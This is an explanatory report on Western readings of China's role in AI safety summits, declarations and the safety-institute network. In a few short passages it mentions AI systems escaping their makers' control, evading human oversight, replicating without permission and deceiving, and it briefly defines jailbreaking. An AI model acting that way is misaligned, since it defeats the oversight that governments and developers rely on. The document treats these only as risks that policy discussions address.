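# Western readings of China's participation in AI safety summits and institute networks

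## What did China join, and what is in dispute?

Governments have held four summits on advanced artificial intelligence since November 2023, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China sent officials to all four. It signed the main declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but none of the government documents at Seoul. When an international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, China was not among its ten members. Three months later, a group of Chinese research institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Western officials, researchers and journalists disagree about how to interpret this record. It may reflect real worry in China about what advanced AI could do, an attempt to influence the rules, or little more than attendance.

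### The summits and their vocabulary

The British government convened the first summit to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It invited China despite fierce opposition and kept the event small, with 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Seoul was a partly online "mini summit" that added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. France admitted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to the Paris summit and put investment and adoption ahead of risk. New Delhi drew hundreds of thousands of people, and Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for TIME, thought it as much a trade fair as a diplomatic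 meeting. Attendance in 2026 is weaker evidence of an interest in safety than attendance in 2023, because the later summits gave governments many other reasons to come. None of the summits covered military AI. A note at the head of the Paris text, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, limits the text to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the set changes as the technology does. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. The governments at Bletchley thought such harm could occur if people misused a model, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or if a model acted against its makers' intentions and escaped their control.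 In the texts collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers were more specific, naming models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight or replicate without permission.

All this is narrower than what many people call AI safety, which also covers biased decisions, privacy breaches and faked images. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean preventing runaway models, hacked systems or politically unwelcome output. Western readers therefore can't infer a policy on catastrophic risk from the word alone. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, for example, requires *anquan* evaluations mainly to keep out politically sensitive content, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out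 in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

A summit declaration records what governments believe and intend. Governments do not ratify it, and unlike a treaty, it creates no obligations under international law for which other states could hold them to account. European Union member states cleared the Paris text in a written procedure that opened on 5 February 2025 and closed the next evening, four days before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) lists the text as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The declarations' wording is also noncommittal. At Bletchley, governments resolved to cooperate "as appropriate" and left room for national circumstances. At New Delhi, they took note of initiatives they described as voluntary, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding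 steps* (2026) reported that the text contained no concrete commitment.

Signing a summit declaration means letting one's country appear on a list. The Bletchley Declaration lists names under the heading "The countries represented were", and the New Delhi declaration lists them under a heading for endorsing countries. Because this requires little of a country, the argument about China keeps returning to what it did afterwards. Refusals to sign are also hard to interpret. The United States and Britain both declined to sign in Paris. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, while Britain wanted more clarity on governance and harder thinking about national security.

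An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, and often tests for, risks from advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit. Their staff test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. They also compare methods with counterparts abroad and do research, some of it on "safety cases", which are a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Some institutes have a different focus. Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither government mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Several institutes have also changed their names, including the British one, now the AI Security Institute, and the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

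At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to link AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in San Francisco in November 2024, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its first ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing Chinese institutions, more loosely structured than the British or American institute, and its main task is to represent China abroad.

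### The record

| Event | Date | Who represented China | Document | Did China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, first day | 1 November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration | Yes |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, second day | 2 November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, by his ministry's account | Chair's statement on safety testing | No |
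| AI Seoul Summit, leaders' session | 21 May 2024 | Nobody | Seoul Declaration and annexed Statement of Intent | No |
| AI Seoul Summit, ministers' session | 22 May 2024 | Government delegation | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No |
| AI Seoul Summit, company pledges | May 2024 | Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Zhipu AI only |
| First meeting of the institute network, San Francisco | November 2024 | Individual experts | Network mission statement | No |
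| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Government delegation | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Yes |

China's next major step in AI diplomacy came outside the summit series, when the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, was established in July 2026.

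Some of the entries under "No" reflect other governments' choices as much as China's. The leaders' session at Seoul produced two of the summit's three government texts, and the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. China attended that meeting but did not join the ministers' statement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that day. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, includes China among the governments but does not name its delegate.

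Even China's attendance on the second day of the Bletchley summit is disputed. Britain did not list China among that day's "like-minded" participants, and no Chinese delegate appeared in the group photograph. The next day, China's science ministry insisted that Wu had been there, The Japan Times (2023) reported, while Britain declined to explain why China was missing from its list. The second-day statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), also does not name China among the governments it lists.

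Accounts of the New Delhi summit differ in a similar way. Perrigo described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. Yet according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG, 2026), Chen Jiachang spoke at the plenary, and officials from the foreign and science ministries attended. One of the institute's scholars had also submitted recommendations on the final documents. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists China among the endorsers. The two accounts are compatible if Perrigo was judging China's presence against its weight in the field, since a vice minister is modest representation for the world's second AI power.

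### Who is doing the reading

The Western readers of this record are roughly governments, think tanks and journalists, and their interests differ. As host, Britain had a diplomatic success to announce, and the UK government (2023) put China and the United States at the head of the "leading AI nations" that had reached a "world-first agreement". In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned against partnership with authoritarian regimes, which CSIS took as a hint at China. Researchers have had more time to study the record and less at stake in it. Singer and colleagues, whose paper the Carnegie Endowment published, drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, also uses Chinese sources. Journalists wrote soon after the events. Henshall (2023) published *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety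 Summit Was So Significant* in TIME one day after Bletchley closed, and cautioned that questions about cooperation with the United States remained.

"Western" here describes the debate people write for, whatever their nationality, and some sources are hard to classify. Concordia AI is the clearest case. It is based in Beijing and publishes an English-language newsletter, AI Safety in China, which reported what Wu told the opening plenary at Bletchley. Its founder, Brian Tse, was invited to Bletchley, and Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organisations with a place at Seoul. One of its staff also helped to write the International AI Safety Report, the scientific survey that Britain commissioned after Bletchley. Concordia therefore takes part in the process it reports on. Its newsletter is a good guide to what Chinese officials and laboratories have done, but it is a less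 independent source on their reasons.

### Three readings

Most Western interpretations lean towards one of three views. One, the engagement reading, is that China's participation reflects concern about severe AI risk among people who can influence its policy. The best evidence for this comes from the people involved. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if nothing is done "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, another of the experts behind CnAISDA, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and has signed international warnings about loss of control.

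According to the presence reading, China attends summits and signs statements without changing what it does. The support for this reading is mostly a lack of evidence that China has changed. Singer and colleagues, who take the Chinese experts' worries seriously, still found in June 2025 that CnAISDA had yet to turn its engagement abroad into substantive safety policy at home, particularly on rigorous evaluation of Chinese frontier models.

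Proponents of the influence reading think China takes part to gain standing, information and a say over the rules, whatever it thinks of the risks. DigiChina traces this ambition to a 2017 State Council plan that promised active participation in the global governance of AI, and sees CnAISDA as a sign that China still wants a say. The officials' speeches fit this reading. Wu told the Bletchley summit that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", as Reuters reported, and Chen in New Delhi presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for AI development in the Global South. Both men also spoke of risk or safety, but much of what they said was about who gets the technology and who governs it.

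These views can all be true together, because one is about what certain people believe, another about what the state does, and the third about what the state wants. Singer and colleagues come close to holding all three. They write that the experts "appear genuinely concerned", that the government's support for CnAISDA probably stems mainly from "aspirations for global participation", and that domestic policy had not yet followed. The remaining disagreement is over how far the worried experts are influencing the government and how far it is using them.

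China's later conduct can help settle which reading is right, since the readings imply different behavior. If the engagement reading is right, concern about safety should show up inside China, where it wins no credit with foreign delegates. Evidence would include Chinese rules or standards that deal with weapons and loss of control, tests of Chinese models for those dangers, and safety frameworks from Chinese companies. The work should also continue after the summits no longer focus on safety.

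If the presence reading is right, the signatures should have no visible effect. Chinese regulation would continue to deal with content and growth, Zhipu AI's pledge would not lead to a published framework, and CnAISDA would do little beyond holding events.

If the influence reading is right, China would put its effort wherever it can get a say. It would sign broad texts that treat it as an equal, avoid texts that others drafted or that might open its models to outside testing, and give increasing weight to the United Nations and to bodies it hosts. Its talk of catastrophic risk would vary with the audience.

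Some events fit all three readings. The launch of CnAISDA would have suited a scientist afraid of AI, a ministry that wanted influence abroad and a ministry that wanted to appear active. Domestic testing helps more to distinguish the readings because it takes Chinese developers time and money, but only if the tests go beyond the political content that the Communist Party would police anyway. As an early check, Singer and colleagues proposed looking at how seriously China's top leaders would treat frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments would follow.

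## What did China's signature at Bletchley show?

Britain first suggested that only "like-minded" governments would come to Bletchley, then backed away, according to Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter. This change started a public argument about what a Chinese promise on AI would be worth.

### The fight over the invitation

In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a summary of expert views from the Centre for the Governance of AI, several contributors who favored inviting China described the summit as a chance that might not come again. They argued that China was likely to stay outside the OECD and G7 talks on AI, that its own policy might stay open to outside ideas only for a while, and that Beijing would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had started writing without it. One contributor opposed an invitation.

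Ministers gave a simpler reason for inviting China. A week before the summit, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak argued that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had to defend the invitation during a row over alleged spying in Parliament. LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* reports that he described British policy as protecting the country's institutions, aligning with partners and engaging with China where that served the national interest. Both arguments hold as long as China builds powerful AI systems, even if it doesn't share Britain's worries about them.

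The best-known objection came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, who published a letter asking him to withdraw China's invitation. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her as writing that Beijing sees AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She reminded Sunak that Oliver Dowden, by then his deputy, had decided in 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks, and she thought the same reasoning should have applied to the summit. She also thought that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed there, as HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* reported.

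Besides Truss, others in Sunak's party called for China to be excluded, The Independent reported. Some lawmakers questioned whether a country that the West regards as a technological rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology. Air Street Press argued more broadly that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, especially when they had yet to agree on many of the issues among themselves.

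Sunak let China into part of the summit. On the opening day, Dowden told Bloomberg that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Beijing had accepted its invitation, but as late as 26 October Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

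### The Chinese delegation and the second day

Chinese representatives attended, and Britain gave them a prominent place. The published programme set aside part of the opening plenary for "nations at the frontier of AI development" (UK government, 2023), and Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke there on the same stage as the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The UK government's attendee list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Academy who works on AI ethics and safety, chaired the discussion of unpredicted leaps in what frontier models can do.

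Western reporters picked out the passages on equal rights in Wu's speech, but he also spoke about safety. He called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Wu's own ministry had already demanded human control in ethical norms published in 2021, as Singer and colleagues point out, so at Bletchley he was repeating an existing Chinese position to a foreign audience.

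Wu spent much of the rest of his time on who should have AI and who should govern it. He asked for a greater voice for developing countries and for AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms. Henshall reported that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, heard two messages for the United States in this. Drexel thought the defence of open release suited China, which benefits from freely available models, while some in the West were moving away from the practice for fear of misuse. He took the claim that every nation has a right to develop AI as an allusion to American controls on the export of advanced chips, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

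Zeng took a different position on open source. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reports that, in summing up his group's discussion, he asked whether the practice could continue for large models with "very large uncertainties", and how anyone could prevent their misuse. A Chinese scientist and a Chinese minister therefore gave the summit different advice on one of the main questions in frontier safety, so whether "China's position" at Bletchley seems concerned depends on which of them the reader counts.

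It is harder to establish whether Britain shut China out of the second day. That day, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that the talks did not include Chinese representatives. China's science ministry contradicted this a day later, and two later accounts support the ministry. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places Wu in the closed-door meetings of government leaders. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days but were not invited to one public meeting on safety and security risks. Both accounts may rest on the ministry's word. Still, the British government had an easy chance to deny the claim but would not comment on any country's participation. Most likely, Wu attended at least some of the closed sessions and Britain kept him out of the public ones.

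Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* offered possible reasons for the discretion. Britain may have wanted to present a united front, China had not backed the day's agreement on model testing, and Wu was junior to the others in the room, including the US vice president.

The testing agreement shows the terms of China's attendance better than the seating does. Ten countries and the European Union agreed that governments should ensure that outside evaluators test frontier models built in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to share results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be used. Ten companies took part, none of them Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list. The UK government described the intended partners as governments "with aligned interests".

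China's absence from this agreement could mean that it refused to join or that nobody asked it to. Its ministry declined to say why it had not agreed to the proposal. When a reporter asked Sunak why China had not been invited to discuss testing, he replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, which suggests the choice was at least partly British. Wu had called for a testing system the day before, so China's absence is poor evidence that it opposed testing in principle. But his speech does not show that China would have let foreign officials see its results.

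### What the signatories promised

Most of the Bletchley Declaration sets out a shared view of the problem. It uses the word "catastrophic" once, where the signatories say that the capabilities of the most advanced models carry "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They name misuse and loss of control as the causes, and admit that these capabilities are poorly understood and hard to predict.

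For a Chinese government, this was a real statement about loss of control, made jointly with the United States. But in the same declaration the signatories also affirm the need to address human rights, bias and privacy, recognise the value of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and welcome policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. These last points were close to Wu's own themes, and a government unconcerned about loss of control could have signed because of them.

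The promises about action are loose. The signatories' agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country writes its own and these may differ. Responsibility for safety testing falls mainly on the developers of powerful models, and governments only "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. A Chinese official could truthfully claim to be following all of this without changing any domestic rules.

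The promise on research is also weaker than it may sound. Signatories resolve to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". This network covers existing and new collaboration of every kind, whether between two countries or many, so almost any joint research project would count. It has no members, staff or budget, though the phrase could easily be mistaken for a plan to link national institutes. When governments formed the institute network a year later without China, they may have gone against the spirit of "inclusive", but the declaration had not promised China a seat.

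The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, does not require signatories to report on their progress, meet a deadline or be assessed by anyone. The closest it comes to setting a date is the signatories' hope of meeting again in 2024.

The countries represented at Bletchley also made a more concrete commitment outside the declaration. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they agreed on the second day to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every country had committed to nominate experts. Chinese scientists' work on the resulting International AI Safety Report remains the clearest case of China doing something it had agreed to at Bletchley. Zeng sat on the report's expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was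 a senior adviser. Taking part required little more from China than a few people's time, and it gave Chinese experts a view of Western thinking and a chance to contribute.

### The first verdicts

Sunak claimed to have proved wrong both those who had told him not to invite China and those who had told him China would never agree. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government in London, thought Sunak had weathered the controversy. *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, by Sim for the South China Morning Post, quoted Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre, who called the joint signature "very significant" because the two largest technology powers had put aside their differences in the global interest. The title of Cuéllar (2023), *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, expressed a similar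 view.

The declaration only partly supports this. It shows that Beijing and Washington could accept the same description of the danger, but it contains nothing about bilateral work. Neither had to set aside any differences to sign it, and the chip controls stayed in place. Sim also counted the declaration as the first international agreement both countries had signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing, but that comparison overstates its importance because the declaration isn't binding.

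Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the hopeful case more carefully. He told TIME that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without becoming friends, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That precedent shows that hostility doesn't rule out agreement, but it doesn't show that Bletchley was such an agreement. Trager claimed only that later summits might be a useful forum in which cooperation could develop.

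Drexel thought even narrow cooperation would be hard. He said anyone who believed that the two countries were coming together on AI was missing "the forest for the trees", when the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over chips. American diplomats had told him they were frustrated that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems such as climate change to its wider contest with the United States. Wu's speech gives this weak support. He used a safety summit to make a point about chips, but ministers often bring their grievances to summits, and he signed the declaration without getting any concession on chips.

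Truss's prediction is the hardest to test against the text, because the declaration requires so little that a country could hardly break it. The criticism that China gave up nothing by signing is right, but it applies to everyone who signed. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the declaration would have no real impact on regulation anywhere, and that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the G7's code of conduct all had more substance. If signing required little of all 28 countries, a sincere government and a cynical one would both have signed, so an observer can't tell from the signature which kind China's was.

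Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told TIME that China uses its advanced research in computer vision for surveillance at home, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in the international agreements it signs. The Bletchley text includes human rights and privacy among the matters that governments must address, so there was reason from the start to discount China's signature on those subjects at least.

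The declaration's text gives less support to the security objection. It gives no signatory access to another country's models, test results or research. Those sensitive matters fell under the testing agreement, which did not include China. Critics had grounds to worry that delegates might learn things in conversation, but that risk came from admitting China to the summit, and refusing its signature would not have reduced it.

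The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the event for English-language readers in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). Its first sentence says the signatories saw a catastrophic risk to humanity, which is stronger than the declaration's own wording. Most of the article, however, is about China's international standing. The experts it quotes present China as a voice for poorer countries and its regulation as an alternative to the West's, and one of them attacks the "small circle" of like-minded states. This emphasis fits the influence reading. The opening sentence fits it less well, because an article meant only to raise China's prestige would not need to stress catastrophe.

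### Did the summit change the debate in China?

By June 2025 more evidence was available, and Singer and colleagues made a larger claim. They wrote for Carnegie that taking part in international forums and statements, including Bletchley, had legitimised AI safety as a possible policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth. In their account, the institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the summit then gave a group of well-connected Chinese experts a model for one of their own.

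The evidence for copying is good. On the day of the announcements, Zeng told the Bletchley audience that "we should all have something like an AI Safety Institute for our own country", and that the institutes should then work together in a network. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". That September, in a speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. CnAISDA's Chinese name uses the same words. Other groups also sought the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

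Singer and colleagues found no sign that China might set up an institute until June 2024, seven months after Bletchley, when several Chinese panellists at a conference in Beijing responded warmly to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. Other foreign contacts may have mattered as much as the summit.

It is harder to show that Bletchley made AI safety a legitimate subject in China. The best evidence is the Third Plenum of July 2024, though its only connection to Bletchley is that it came afterwards. At this meeting, the Communist Party's leaders set economic and social goals for the next five years, including a system for supervising AI safety. Singer and colleagues describe that goal as the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety to that point. But the plenum's decision did not specify the risks, and the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms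 of international relations".

Chinese concern about extreme risk also predates the summit. Singer and colleagues trace this concern among technical experts back to the late 2010s. In 2019, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who was later close to CnAISDA, led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI controllable. The science ministry issued its norms in 2021. By 2023, Chinese researchers were publishing noticeably more on safety, including surveys of methods for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions.

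In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and business figures joined more than 100 others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Zeng signed it, so he was already worried about the worst outcomes when he arrived at Bletchley six months later. In October prominent Chinese scientists signed an open letter in Oxford calling for coordinated global action against uncontrolled frontier development. On 26 October, less than a week before the summit, Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics co-wrote a paper that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI.

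The May statement is stronger evidence of independent concern than the October texts, which appeared so close to the summit that it may have influenced their timing. Drexel suspected that the 26 October paper's Chinese authors had cleared it with officials, because the authorities dislike petitions. If so, he thought, the officials might share the worry or see other advantages in the safety debate, such as buying time for China's own developers. The government had also launched its Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before Bletchley, so its interest in the subject did not come from the summit.

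The summit therefore explains the form of China's later institution better than the concern behind it. China could have adopted even the form without attending, since Britain and the United States announced their institutes publicly. Attendance may have given Chinese academics political cover. Once a vice minister had put China's name to a text about catastrophic harm, they could raise the subject at home with less risk of sounding eccentric or disloyal. That is plausible in a system where researchers watch for official signals, but the scientists who signed the May statement had already used the word "extinction" without waiting for one.

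## Why did China not sign in Seoul?

China signed none of the government texts from the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months after it had signed at Bletchley. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, in a session that did not include China. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU adopted a separate text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, on 22 May, after talks in which Chinese officials took part. The ministers' statement was therefore the only one of the two that China had a real opportunity to sign.

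Even specialists have been wrong about whether China signed. *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, a generally careful account from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, describes Chinese representatives as signatories of a ministerial statement, but China is not on the official list.

### Counting the signatures

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
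|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
| Countries, besides the EU | 28 | 10 | 27 |
| Bletchley countries missing | – | 18 | 3 (Brazil, China, Ireland) |
| Did the hosts invite China to the session? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did China sign? | Yes | No | No |

Eighteen of the 28 countries on the UK government's Bletchley list did not sign the Seoul leaders' declaration, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. Observers generally don't treat the lack of a signature from these four countries as a retreat from AI safety.

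The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration were those the hosts had invited, and China's was not among them. *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024), published in The Korea Times on the eve of the summit, reported that the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of the EU and other international organisations. With South Korea added as host, those countries and the EU match the signatories exactly. Nam also reported that China had recently confirmed that an official would attend the ministers' session. *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) likewise says Wong was attending at the invitation of the South Korean president and the British prime minister. The declaration's full title, given in *Seoul Declaration for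 Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (Japan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), restricts it to participants in the leaders' session.

The same ten countries and the EU had already agreed the UK government's statement on safety testing on the second day at Bletchley, and their leaders referred to it in Seoul. China's absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration therefore mostly shows whom Britain and South Korea counted as close partners. China might well have refused the text if they had offered it, since the leaders promised in it to "protect and promote democratic values" and to keep supporting a code of conduct that came out of the G7. But the leaders were writing for each other and had no reason to look for wording that Beijing could accept.

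Many more countries signed the ministers' statement. Twenty-five of the Bletchley countries signed it, as did Mexico and New Zealand. The three Bletchley countries that did not sign were China, Brazil and Ireland. Brazil and Ireland are not on either of two official lists of participants, and Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed.

China took part in the Seoul summit. The UK government listed 20 participating governments, and all except China signed the ministers' statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists only the main participants in the ministers' sessions. It names 19 governments, and again all except China signed.

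Countries may not even have needed to attend in order to sign. Nine of the signatories, including Kenya, Indonesia and Mexico, are not on the Japanese list, although the ministry listed only the main participants and some of the nine may have attended. At the least, the hosts seem to have collected signatures widely, which makes China's absence from the signatories stand out more.

### What the ministers agreed

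The ministers' meeting dealt more directly with safety than its broad title suggests. According to the UK government's programme, the first session was on "action to strengthen AI safety". Participants were to present the work of national AI safety institutes and discuss the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. The meeting, according to the programme, included representatives of 30 countries taking part in the report, work that China had joined after Bletchley.

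In Seoul, ministers took up the question of how much risk from frontier AI is too much, which the Bletchley signatories had not addressed. According to the text reproduced by the Australian government, they planned "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from a frontier system "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". For example, governments might agree in advance that a model crosses a threshold if it could meaningfully help a group trying to make a chemical weapon and its developer lacks adequate safeguards. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presents the Seoul agreement as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

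The ministers also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that were built in their jurisdictions and could pose severe risks. They planned to use AI safety institutes or similar bodies to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines.

Much of what the hosts proposed in Seoul came from the testing agreement at Bletchley, which did not include China. They were asking a larger group, including China, to accept a softer version of what the smaller group had already agreed.

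The ministers' statement was still mild. They wrote that assessing risk "may involve" measuring dangerous capabilities and that sharing would happen "as appropriate". No signatory had to let a foreign government test a model or stop a company from releasing one. Some of the wording should also have suited Beijing. The ministers stressed "multilateral discussion", asked for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and promised to involve developing countries. They left out the leaders' reference to democratic values. They mentioned human rights, but so did the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed.

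### Possible reasons

No British, South Korean or Chinese official appears to have said publicly why China did not sign, so every explanation is an inference. In a note to its press release, the UK government said that China had attended in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", and that it looked forward to continued engagement. China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, opened its report, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), with the news that dozens of countries and companies had made new commitments, which suggests that it had no orders to attack the meeting.

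One possible explanation is that nobody asked China to sign. The invitation list fully explains why China did not sign the leaders' declaration, but for the ministers' statement, the hosts would have had to admit China to the talks and then withhold the text. That is possible, since Britain had let China into some parts of the Bletchley summit and kept it out of others. But the hosts had secured signatures from governments as different as Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, and had every reason to want one from the other leading AI power. It would also have been odd for Britain to advertise China's part in the discussions that same day if the hosts had deliberately left China out of the statement.

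Beijing may also simply have been delayed, since it had confirmed its official only shortly before the summit. But governments could join such texts late, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the event. If China had only needed more time, it could presumably have done the same.

**China objected to the text.** This explanation fits what changed between November and May. At Bletchley, China had accepted a general description of the dangers. In Seoul, it would have had to accept, at least in principle, that governments should jointly decide when a model is too dangerous and that outsiders should test it. In *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, read China's conduct as reluctance and summed up its attitude as "I'll come to your party – but I won't have fun".

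Not everyone from China was reluctant. At the ministers' safety session, Brian Tse of Concordia AI called for international "red lines", or risks the world should refuse to tolerate. He wanted testing in every major centre of frontier development to give early warning of models approaching those lines. He also proposed agreed responses for any model that crossed one, which could include mandatory human oversight until its developers had proved it safe. He told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for cybersecurity risks and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Academic groups were studying model autonomy and the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology.

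Tse cited a recent meeting in Beijing where Yoshua Bengio and other leading scientists had agreed on five red lines, among them deception and autonomous replication. The ministers named both as possible sources of severe risk. Tse was speaking for a private organisation, so his remarks do not show the government's position, but they are good evidence that the idea of thresholds was already part of the Chinese debate and that someone in China could have explained it to the delegation.

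If Beijing did object to the text, its most likely concern was who would set the thresholds and check whether a model had crossed them. Later in 2024 a Chinese standards body issued an AI Safety Governance Framework that dealt substantially with frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. So official Chinese bodies were willing to write about these risks in a document they controlled. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and no Chinese official has confirmed it.

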